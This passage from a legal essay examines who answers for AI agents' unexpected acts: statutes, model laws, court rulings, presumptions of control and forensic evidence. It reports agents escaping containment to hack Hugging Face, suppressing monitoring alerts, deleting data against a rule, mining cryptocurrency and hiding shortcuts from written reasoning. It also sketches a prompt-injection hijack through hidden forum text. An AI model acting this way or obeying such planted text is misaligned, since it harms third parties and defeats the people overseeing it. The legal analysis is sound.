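The argument from surprise is strong where a rule depends on what somebody wanted or knew, as with Ben's threat to Carla. It is also fairly strong where a deployer set sensible limits that somebody else undermined. Crane had paid for the best model that Cursor offered, written safety rules and kept the agent to a staging environment. He could fairly say that the token defeated precautions most customers would have thought adequate, although he had left the token where the agent could find it.

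Excusing deployers because their agents surprised them would reward them for not paying attention, since those who look least are surprised most often. Rathbun's deployer arranged to read about the agent's work afterwards instead of answering its questions, and that arrangement would have given them an excuse.

The opposite argument is that releasing a system one cannot predict is itself an exercise of control. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson came close to this argument at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, where he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", Brinsa reports. Brinsa concludes that people engineer autonomy. Somebody picked the model, approved its instructions, gave it passwords and decided whether it had to ask before acting.

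The UK taskforce's draft statement gives a reason not to excuse deployers who lack control over an AI's output. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's summary, explains that the draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its outputs are hard to predict, its reasoning is opaque and users have limited ability to control what it produces. If that lack of control were an excuse, it would excuse everyone who used AI. The final statement does not accept that excuse. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026), it says that a business cannot escape responsibility just because a chatbot produced false information, while developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. If deployers could also plead that the harm was unforeseeable, the loss would often stay with people like the car rental firms, who had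 no part in choosing the software.

The argument from release is strongest where a rule requires precautions or compensation, as trading and drone rules do. It also applies well to a deployer who could have stopped the agent, as Rathbun's deployer could have after the first complaint. It is weak where the legal question is about a particular act, because releasing an agent is only a decision to run a risk. The deployer's decision has even less connection to what a hijacker chooses to do with the agent.

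Ferguson also overstated the facts. According to Brinsa, he said that when companies had claimed a system had slipped out of human control, the records later showed it doing what it had been told. The July records do not fit that pattern well. OpenAI had told its agents to exploit software, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew Hugging Face was outside their task. Ferguson also has not always held that releasing a tool makes its maker answerable for the results. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service, arguing that the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the tool to break the law.

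Whether an act was unexpected also depends on how broadly one describes it. OpenAI did not expect its agents to attack Hugging Face, but by late May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar escapes reported by Anthropic and dozens more incidents that METR has documented across the major AI companies. A company that runs such tests today may not know where an escaping agent would go, but it can no longer say it did not expect one to try. One issue in California's suit against OpenAI is how much the company should have expected in July.

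## Laws and rulings on the defence that the software acted by itself

The defence that software acted by itself has drawn four legal responses so far. Some legislatures forbid it. A United Nations model law on automated contracts attributes the software's acts to its user, with limited relief if an act was unexpected. American judges and officials call an AI agent a tool, but must still decide whose tool it was. In negligence and similar cases, such as California's suit against OpenAI, the dispute is about what the defendant should have foreseen.

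### Barring the defence

California's AB 316 has barred the autonomy defence in civil cases since 1 January 2026. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section covers both the developer and the deployer of a model, but it does not specify which of them should pay.

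Legislators passed AB 316 as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) notes that there were no examples of defendants succeeding with the defence that the software acted by itself. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system. California Legislature's *AB 316* records that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence are still allowed. The final text lets a defendant present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that somebody else was partly at fault.

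Suppose Carla lives in California and sues Ben for negligence over his agent's threat. Ben cannot argue that he owes nothing because the agent decided to threaten her. He can still argue that a careful seller would not have expected a threat from a friendly sales agent, or that text planted by a stranger caused the message. The statute lets him support either argument with evidence of how the agent came to act without instructions.

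The statute is harder to apply to claims that require intent. An *affirmative defence*, such as self-defence, defeats a claim even if the claimant proves all of it. Ben's evidence that he never ordered a threat instead denies part of what Carla has to prove. The statute does not mention such evidence, and Carla's lawyer might try to exclude it. Excluding it would turn the statute into a deeming rule about Ben's state of mind, which seems wrong. According to the committee's analysis, plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims, and defendants may answer with relevant evidence. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill would not make cases easier to prove.

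The law firm Baker Botts fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had larger hopes for it. Her *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents it as a guardrail that will hold up as the technology evolves. The statute should at least not go out of date quickly, because its definition of AI covers systems with any degree of autonomy.

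Utah's 2024 rule is narrower, applying only to generative AI and to the consumer protection laws that a state agency enforces. A business that breaks one of these laws cannot argue in its defence that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. The rule does not remove any requirement to prove state of mind, so if a law prohibits only knowing deception, the state must still prove that somebody knew.

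### Attributing the act and allowing for surprise

Software that behaves unexpectedly is particularly difficult for contract law, because a contract rests on what two parties agreed to. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a state enacts it.

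Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and a court may not decide otherwise just because the outcome was unexpected. Under the guide, judges should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, and can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. The last two factors correspond to limiting the means and taking the benefit, two of the four senses of control. The person need not know about each step the system takes.

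Article 8 then restricts what the other party can do with the action. That party may not rely on it if both of these conditions hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose Ben tells his agent to order 10 boxes of batteries and it orders 1,000. Article 7 attributes the order to him. If the agent has always ordered correctly and nothing warned him of such errors, he probably meets the first condition of Article 8. The second depends on whether the supplier should realise that the order is a mistake. A supplier that has sent Ben 10 boxes every month for two years should realise this, and cannot hold him to the order. A wholesaler that has never dealt with Ben and often receives orders of that size has no reason to suspect a mistake, so Ben is bound unless the ordinary law of mistake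 helps him.

If the supplier also uses an agent, no human may have seen the order before the batteries left the warehouse. The second condition still applies, because it covers what a reasonable person in the supplier's position would have known, and the supplier's sales records show Ben's usual quantity.

The guide extends Article 8 to programming errors and third-party interference, so Ben could also invoke it if text planted on a website had inflated the order. It does not specify who must prove the two conditions, because the drafters did not want to set a presumption or allocate the burden of proof. States may also leave Article 8 out, since many drafters thought that existing contract law could handle unexpected actions by software. Businesses can settle these matters in their own contracts, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez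 de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for doing so. The European Law Institute had not adopted them at the time of the May draft.

Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a dispute of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left it with almost no orders to match. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed a fallback price for such moments, and its software sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had made a mistake, so B2C2 could not hold them to the trades.

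The programs were *deterministic*, meaning that they always respond to the same input in the same way, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. The programmer had not written the fallback price to exploit anyone's mistake, so B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

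The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent, because nobody writes down in advance the price it will offer. Lord Mance's question can still be asked about an agent, and it resembles the second condition of Article 8. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which a user's state of mind could be inferred from the system's design and how the user put it into operation, but it left the matter to judges.

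In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the person dealing with the software had no reason to suspect a mistake. Jake Moffatt was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, and the airline's chatbot said that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-fare ticket. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to ask for it before the flight. It argued in effect that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

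The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The California Senate Judiciary Committee used the case to illustrate the defence. According to the committee, the tribunal found it obvious that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Article 8 would not have protected Air Canada, because a reasonable passenger would have believed the chatbot's answer.

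### Calling the agent a tool

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the American appeals court that decided *Cobbler*, considered who is acting when an AI agent visits a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon blocked the assistant, demanded that Perplexity stop, and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A trial judge granted an injunction against Perplexity, but the appeals court lifted it.

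WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. Only the browser on the user's own computer contacts Amazon's servers.
2. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so Perplexity does not "access" them.
4. The assistant cannot access them in Perplexity's place, because the law is about access by a person.

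The Ninth Circuit judges treated the user as the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. They wrote that however advanced the assistant was, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

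Calling the assistant a tool ruled out only the assistant itself as the visitor to Amazon. The judges needed the technical facts to choose between the user and Perplexity, and they might choose differently if an agent worked from a browser on its developer's servers. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. A developer might therefore be able to shift responsibility to its users by rerouting traffic, without changing how much control they have over the agent in practice. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine what each developer does for its users and to hold it responsible once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line".

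The assistant did nothing unexpected in this case, since users had asked it to shop on Amazon. The court noted that it "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). If Ann asked her agent for a cheap bicycle lock and it guessed a password to enter a dealers-only shop, she would be the one who entered, on the court's reasoning, but she would not have done so intentionally, as the statute requires. The judges wrote that they were not establishing a new legal regime for agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

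President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the same limit. Signed on 2 June, it tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". Its wording assumes that a person is using each agent, though it does not call agents tools. The order does not alter the hacking law, so a prosecutor would still have to prove intent against a company whose agent broke in without being asked to.

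FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson explicitly compared agents to tools in his September speech. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" The comparison assumes that the tool did what it was told, which is in dispute when an agent surprises its deployer. Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" is stronger, because records can show what a company authorised. The comparison also suits consumer protection law better than criminal law, since the FTC can usually prove that a business deceived consumers without proving that it meant to.

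The following week Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that agents do not act independently of their creators. He nevertheless thought that the hacking laws were poorly suited to agents, because those laws depend on what a person intended.

### Human agents who exceed their authority

The judges could have compared Comet's assistant to an employee, since the law has long dealt with employees who exceed their authority. A company must honour a purchase contract that an employee signed without permission if it gave the seller reason to believe the employee had authority (*apparent authority*) or if it accepts the deal afterwards (*ratification*). An employer is also usually liable for harm that an employee causes in the course of the job, even against orders.

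These rules suit software when they depend on what the employer did. Ben gave his agent the BrightLane account, so customers may reasonably believe that promises made through the account come from him. If he learns that the agent has sold lights at half price and he keeps the money, he has ratified the sales.

Rules on an employer's liability work less well for software when they depend on the agent's motives or its response to instructions. An employer can escape liability if the employee was pursuing private ends, such as a driver who takes the van to visit a friend and hits a cyclist on the way. Alibaba's coding agent diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining but had no personal use for the proceeds, so it is unclear whether it was still working for its deployer. Instructions also limit a human more reliably, because an employee who ignores them may lose the job. PocketOS's agent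 deleted the company's data despite a written rule against destructive commands.

Software differs most from an employee when the employer avoids liability. An employee who exceeds his authority is personally liable, usually to the other party to the contract as well as to the employer. If Ben avoided liability because his software agent exceeded its authority, the customer would have nobody to sue except perhaps the developer. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality" and applies agency law only to the humans who use them. If Ben's employee Dev runs the purchasing agent, Article 7 may attribute an order to Dev, and agency law then determines whether Dev's order binds Ben.

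### Asking what was foreseeable

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's suit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit does not depend on showing that anyone wanted the July break-in at Hugging Face, which Bonta called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He calls OpenAI's conduct a *public nuisance*, a legal wrong against the community at large, and wants the court to change the company's practices and take any profits it made from them.

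Florida brought a wider set of claims in an earlier suit over ChatGPT, alleging negligence, strict liability, deception and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Foreseeability is central to negligence, whereas strict liability would leave the defendants less room to argue that they took care.

In a negligence claim over the break-in, a court would apply California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care". Courts usually ask whether the defendant should have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact events. On that test, a break-in somewhere was foreseeable once an OpenAI team noticed the unauthorised internet access in May, even if the choice of Hugging Face was not.

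Some of Bonta's other evidence is weaker on this point. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". Only the incidents that happened before July and that OpenAI knew about support his case here. He also relies on OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. That report is better support for a court order about future conduct than for a claim about what the company should have expected in July.

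OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A company can defend a negligence claim partly by showing that it took the care usual in its industry, but this reply also suggests that the danger was well known. A better argument for OpenAI is that its agents got into Hugging Face partly through a previously unknown vulnerability. Another is that the tests were meant to find out what the models could do, and heavy liability for tests that go wrong could discourage companies from testing. The state can answer that a company unsure of a system's abilities has more reason to contain it.

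AB 316 would allow OpenAI to make all of these arguments, as long as its defence did not depend on the agents having acted by themselves. That restriction might not apply to Bonta's suit, because the statute covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff" and the state is suing over a danger to the public.

### What happens to a presumption

None of these answers is itself a rebuttable presumption, but each could affect one. Suppose BrightLane's account promises Carla free replacement lights for life, which Ben never authorised, and Carla lives where a rule like Malaysia's section 114A applies. The law presumes that Ben published the promise unless he proves otherwise. The table shows how much his surprise would help him if the same place also adopted one of the answers.

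| Answer | What Ben's surprise is worth | What else he could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on the autonomy defence (AB 316) | Nothing by itself | Somebody else made the post, the harm was unforeseeable, or another party shares the fault |
| Attribution to the user (Article 7) | Nothing, if he was using the agent to deal with customers | Somebody else was using it, or he and Carla had agreed on another procedure |
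| Protection against surprise (Article 8) | Something, if Carla should have noticed it | Carla's earlier dealings with him, or an absurd offer |
| Agent as a tool (*Amazon v. Perplexity*) | Nothing on who acted, but possibly a lot on intent | Technical evidence that another person was using the agent |
| Foreseeability | Possibly everything in a negligence claim | Tests, warnings and precautions |

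Article 7 comes closest to making the presumption impossible to rebut. Once Carla shows that Ben was using the agent to deal with customers, the promise is his, even if he can show that he did not expect it. The article therefore works as a deeming rule, though Ben may still dispute that he was the user. Article 8 can then release him from the promise, though it still counts as his. AB 316 rules out only one kind of rebuttal. The tool label prevents Ben from blaming the agent but leaves him free to blame another person.

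A foreseeability test does not affect the presumption. Even if Ben cannot rebut the presumption that he published the post, he may avoid damages for negligence by showing that he took reasonable care. Defendants can easily confuse the two arguments, and a court that accepted careful testing as disproof of publication would be mixing up who acted with who was at fault.

Legislators can also create a presumption that favours the developer. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed a rebuttable presumption against liability for harm from an AI model that an approved private organisation had certified. The injured person would have had to rebut it, probably with evidence that only the developer held.

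### Gaps and the bills before Congress

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law protects the public better than new rules would. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, also wants the authorities to enforce existing law against AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

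Other lawyers doubt that existing law reaches far enough. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, warns that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and still "no one could be liable under current law". Anthropic has disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. Knowingly doing that would normally be an offence for a person, but if nobody at the company knew of the tip, nobody had the guilty mind that the offence requires. It is also unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should be held responsible. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds the gaps most serious for model developers.

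Weil's warning is convincing for crimes that require intent. It goes too far if it covers civil claims as well, since an injured person can sue a careless deployer for negligence, and AB 316 stops the deployer from arguing that the agent acted by itself. But American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, which is the kind of loss suffered by the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS.

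Two proposals in Congress would give injured people more to rely on. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable for not reasonably restricting its models' ability to hack, and the developer could defend itself with its test results and safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make a developer liable even for harm that occurred despite reasonable care. Test results and safeguards would not excuse the developer, whose position would resemble that of an aircraft's owner under section 76 of the UK's Civil Aviation Act. As Stanciuc describes them, both proposals concern developers, so a deployer surprised by its software's actions would still have to rely on existing law.

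## Evidence that could rebut a presumption of control

Ben's surprise at his agent's conduct is only his word, and a bare denial did not rebut Malaysia's presumption in *Husam Musa*. A person whom the law presumes to be in control of an agent needs to prove something more specific. There are three possibilities:

1. *Another controller.* Somebody else was directing the agent with his permission.
2. *Hijacking.* Somebody took the agent over without his permission.
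3. *Loss despite safeguards.* Nobody else was directing the agent, but it got past limits that a careful person would have thought sufficient.

Proof that someone else was in control or that there was a hijacking can defeat a rebuttable presumption that Ben published a post, because it contradicts the presumed fact. Some rules require more, such as the Rome Convention, under which the person entitled to control a stolen aircraft must prove due care. If Ben claims instead that he lost control despite safeguards, his case is weaker because he admits that he was in charge. That claim helps him only where the law excuses people who took reasonable care, as British aviation law does, or where the claimant has to prove negligence.

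The claims can also undermine each other. If Ben proves that nobody else could get into the agent's account, he has good evidence that his security was careful, but he has also nearly ruled out the possibility that someone else controlled the agent. His lawyer should look at the records before choosing which claim to make.

### What each record can show

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
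|---|---|---|
| Credentials and delegation records: which passwords and keys existed, who received them and what each allowed | Whose key opened the account, and whether Ben had given anyone access | Who was holding the key at the time |
| Instructions and permissions | What Ben asked for and prohibited, and what the agent was technically able to do | Whether the agent followed the instructions, or whether Ben gave it others elsewhere |
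| Action logs | What the agent read and did, in what order and when | Why it did it |
| Change history | Who altered the model, the instructions or the tools, and whether Ben had tested the version that misbehaved | Whether the change caused the act |
| Stop commands and their results | When Ben tried to stop the agent and whether it stopped | Whether a more attentive person would have tried sooner |
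| Traces of planted instructions | That hostile text reached the agent before the act | Who planted it, or whether the agent acted because of it |
| Reruns of the agent | How often the same agent does the same thing in similar conditions | What happened on the night |

### Proving that somebody else was in control

Suppose Dev also has access to the BrightLane agent, and at 23:10 on the night of the threat somebody adds the instruction "stand up to people who attack us". If Dev has his own login, the change history will show that he added it. If he and Ben share a password, it will show only that somebody who knew the password added it.

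Even clear proof that Dev chose the instruction may not be enough, depending on which sense of control the law presumes. Ben could still have switched the agent off. If the law presumes that he could have stopped it, he would need different evidence, such as a record that Dev had changed the password the week before or a contract showing that Ben had sold the account.

Agents increasingly use common standards to connect to tools and to one another. These standards can record that an agent had permission to act, but, as *Law at the Speed of AI* points out, they cannot establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the authority behind the permission. A company trying to show that someone else controlled an agent may discover that the controller was an employee whose agent nobody had approved. On the paper's strict view, directors must keep themselves informed,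 so they ought to know about harm from unapproved agents.

Actions are hardest to trace when one agent passes work to another. If Ben's agent hands its replies to a marketing agency's agent, the forum's records will show only that BrightLane posted the threat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes a record called *decision–action lineage*, which runs from the source data through each inference, decision and action to the effect. It has minimum fields for every stage and an entry for every handoff between agents. The handoff entry would show Ben what his agent asked for and what came back. This would help him rebut a presumption that he wrote the words, but it would not help him if he had a non-transferable duty.

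### Proving a hijacking

A hijacker who steals a password usually leaves a record of an unfamiliar login. If the hijacker instead plants instructions in something the agent reads, the agent carries them out with its own valid key, so the security records may look normal and the only trace may be a few lines of text.

Ben would therefore need to show several things in order:

1. The hostile text existed, and the agent read it before it threatened Carla.
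2. The text called for something like the threat.
3. The agent behaved differently after reading it.
4. The same agent, without the text, does not make such threats.

Suppose the action log shows that at 02:14 the agent opened a forum post containing a hidden instruction, in white text, for any AI reader to tell complainers that it had their address. At 02:15 the agent answered Carla. That is strong evidence on the first two points. If the hidden instruction had only been to recommend a rival's lights, Ben would have proved that somebody tried to steer his agent, but very little about the threat.

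The evidence is also easy to lose. Many logs record the address of a page but not its contents, and whoever planted the text can delete it the next day, so Ben needs a copy of what the agent received. He must also answer the suspicion that he planted the text himself, since anyone can post on a forum.

### Proving that control was lost despite safeguards

Here the most useful records date from before the incident: the limits Ben set, the tests he ran, and how he responded to any earlier warnings. Evidence about the stop command can both help and hurt him. If Ben ordered the agent to stop at 07:02 and it stopped at once, he has proved that he could have stopped it all along. If it carried on, he has proved that he lost control, but he must explain why he relied on a stop command that did not work, as the drone company at Goodwood would have had to.

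Other suppliers are building stopping mechanisms that do not depend on the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave. A record from separate hardware is better evidence of whether a stop worked than the agent's own report that it stopped.

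*Operational Agency* suggests that courts use such records after the event to examine three features of the AI system as proxies for what the law asks about a person: its pursuit of goals for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. Safety design is well suited to assessing a claim that control was lost despite safeguards, because people chose the design. Using the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent is much riskier. OpenAI's agents plainly pursued the break-in at Hugging Face as a goal, but that alone does not show that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

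How much care is enough depends on what a deployer should expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that, given published incidents, any deployer ought to know that agents can exceed their instructions and cause harm. On that view, Ben needs records showing that he had limited the agent's authority and could revoke it. This seems right for a threat or a false promise, which agents have produced before, but it would be too strict for a kind of failure that nobody had yet reported.

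### How much a warning sign proves

Suppose investigators have traced 1,000 harmful acts to accounts that agents were running, and hijackers were behind 50 of the acts. A warning sign, such as a login from a new device in the previous hour, appears in 80% of the hijackings and 5% of the other cases. These figures are invented.

Ben's records show the sign, as do the records in 40 of the 50 hijackings and, on average, 47.5 of the other 950 cases. Since 40 of those 87.5 cases are hijackings, Ben has about a 46% chance of having been a victim. The chance is below half because, although the sign is 16 times as common in hijackings as in other cases, there are 19 times as many other cases.

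Suppose a second sign, such as hostile text in the pages the agent had just read, is as reliable as the first and independent of it.

| What Ben's records show | Hijackings that match | Other cases that match | Chance of hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet examined | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| First sign present | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Both signs present | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |
| First sign present, second looked for and absent | 8 | 45.1 | 15% |

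If the presumption shifts the burden of persuasion, as on Morgan's view, Ben must show that a hijacking is more than 50% likely. One sign of a hijacking gets him to 46%, and two take him well past 50%. If the presumption shifts only the burden of production, as on Thayer's view, he needs evidence from which a reasonable jury could find a hijacking. Strictly, 46% alone is not enough for that either. But Ben would also testify that he was asleep and did not recognise the device, and the presumption would then probably disappear. Carla would have to persuade the court that he was in control. In a criminal trial where the prosecution keeps the whole burden, a 46% chance that a stranger did it is clearly a reasonable doubt.

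The 93% figure assumes that the two signs are independent, and they may not be. If half of the innocent cases with the first sign also have the second, perhaps because people who travel use both new devices and strange websites, the chance of hijacking when both signs are present falls to 57%. The overall rate of hijacking matters as much. A single sign would give an 80% chance if hijackers were behind 200 of the 1,000 acts, but only about 14% if they were behind 10. Nobody has reliable figures for how often strangers take over agents, so an expert who offered a court a precise percentage would be claiming too much. English judges are wary of such calculations in any case. In *R v Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal disapproved of asking jurors to use this kind of formula. A second, unrelated sign would help Ben far more than further proof of the first.

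### Running the agent again

An expert can give a copy of the agent the same instructions and messages and see whether it threatens Carla again. But one rerun proves almost nothing, because a model usually picks each word partly at random and can reply differently to the same input. Even with the randomness switched off, small differences in hardware can change the output.

Rerunning the agent many times shows how it tends to behave. Suppose the expert runs it 200 times with the hidden lettering in the forum post and 200 times without, and the agent makes threats in 60 runs with the lettering and in none without. That is good evidence that the lettering caused the threat, and stronger than anything in the action log, which shows only that one event followed another.

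Reruns that produce no threat are less helpful than Ben might hope. Suppose the agent, with nobody interfering, threatens a critic once in every 500 replies. An expert who ran it 100 times would have about an 82% chance of seeing no threat, and might wrongly conclude that only a hijacker could have caused one. Yet if the agent writes 2,000 replies a year, it will make about four threats. To rule out a fault that occurs once in 500 replies, the expert needs several times 500 reruns.

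The copy must also match the original. The developer may have replaced the model since, the web pages may have changed, and the agent may have had notes from earlier conversations that nobody saved. Models sometimes behave differently when the situation looks like a test. An opponent can use any of these differences to argue that the expert tested a different agent.

### What a model's written reasoning is worth

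Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a deployer who has kept that text will want to show it to the court. The text can be valuable, as it was to the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, but like the PocketOS agent's "confession", it may leave out what actually influenced the act.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not feed into any product, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty,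 mentions stayed roughly constant.

If a model's reasoning does not mention a shortcut, a court could treat that silence as evidence that the model did not take one. Assuming a model never mentions a shortcut it did not take, silence would divide the odds of a shortcut by about nine at the start of Google's run, and by less than three at the end. Silence is still some evidence, but its strength depends on how the developer trained the model, which a deployer such as Ben cannot know. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

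Some models can also control what their reasoning says when asked to. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, writes that Google's models are better at this than OpenAI's, and that nobody knew how good Gemini 3.1 Pro was at it because the test did not exist when the model came out. A hijacker could therefore plant text telling a model to threaten Carla and not to mention the instruction in its reasoning. Reasoning that refers to planted text supports Ben's claim, but the lack of any reference is only weak evidence against him.

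### Can anyone trust the logs?

Ben has a motive to edit his logs, and an agent with access to the files may be able to edit them too. If dishonest deployers could fake the warning sign, and it appeared in 20% of cases without a hijacker instead of 5%, a single sign would mean only a 17% chance of hijacking. Records that are easy to fake therefore also weaken honest deployers' cases.

One protection is a *hash chain*. The logging program calculates a short code from each entry together with the code of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its code, so the later codes no longer match. Ben could rewrite the entire chain, so he should also send the latest code to an outsider at regular intervals. An opponent can then check that the log has not changed since that night. The check does not prove that the entries were true or complete when they were written, because the agent may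 have written its own log or some of its actions may have bypassed the logging program.

Records held by parties with no interest in the dispute are usually better evidence than Ben's own log. The forum's login history, the email provider's record of sent messages and the bank's record of payments come from systems that neither Ben nor his agent could alter. If these records agree with his log on the events they cover, a court has reason to believe the log about other events.

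### The English presumption that computers work

In criminal cases in England and Wales, the common law also presumes that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Expert Witness Institute's notice *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a party can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may not have been working properly, and whoever relies on the evidence must then prove that it was. This test is close to Thayer's view and, in theory, easy to meet.

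Whoever runs the computer usually has the evidence of a fault. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* objects that a defendant without access to the system is unlikely to have the necessary evidence. The Post Office prosecutions show how serious this problem can be. The Post Office's accounting program, Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, reported shortfalls at branches. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. Parliament quashed the convictions by an Act of May 2024.

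The litigation over the Post Office's Horizon accounting system was partly a dispute about control. In 2019 the High Court found, in *Bates v Post Office*, that Fujitsu staff had been able to alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Fujitsu had therefore also had control over the accounts for years, and the only records of what its staff did were its own.

Someone accused over an agent's act could face two linked presumptions. The court would presume that the platform's login record was accurate, then use that record as the basis for presuming that the account holder published the post. Malaysia's Evidence Act allows this. Under section 90A, a court presumes that a computer was working properly once somebody responsible for it has signed a certificate, and under section 114A, it presumes that the account holder was the publisher. An error in the login record would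 carry over unnoticed into the second presumption.

The presumption also concerns only whether the computer was working. A log may perfectly record an agent's reasoning even if that reasoning is misleading, so the presumption doesn't help show that what the model wrote is true.

### The slow reform of the presumption

Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed a similar requirement for civil cases in 1995 without replacing it with a presumption, Mayer Brown notes. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back, which would have required prosecutors to give a "reasonable demonstration" that the hardware and software were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).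 *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported reliability requirements for computer evidence, partly because of AI and deepfakes. In March a peer complained that the bill still left in place the "absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable", Parallel Parliament records. A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

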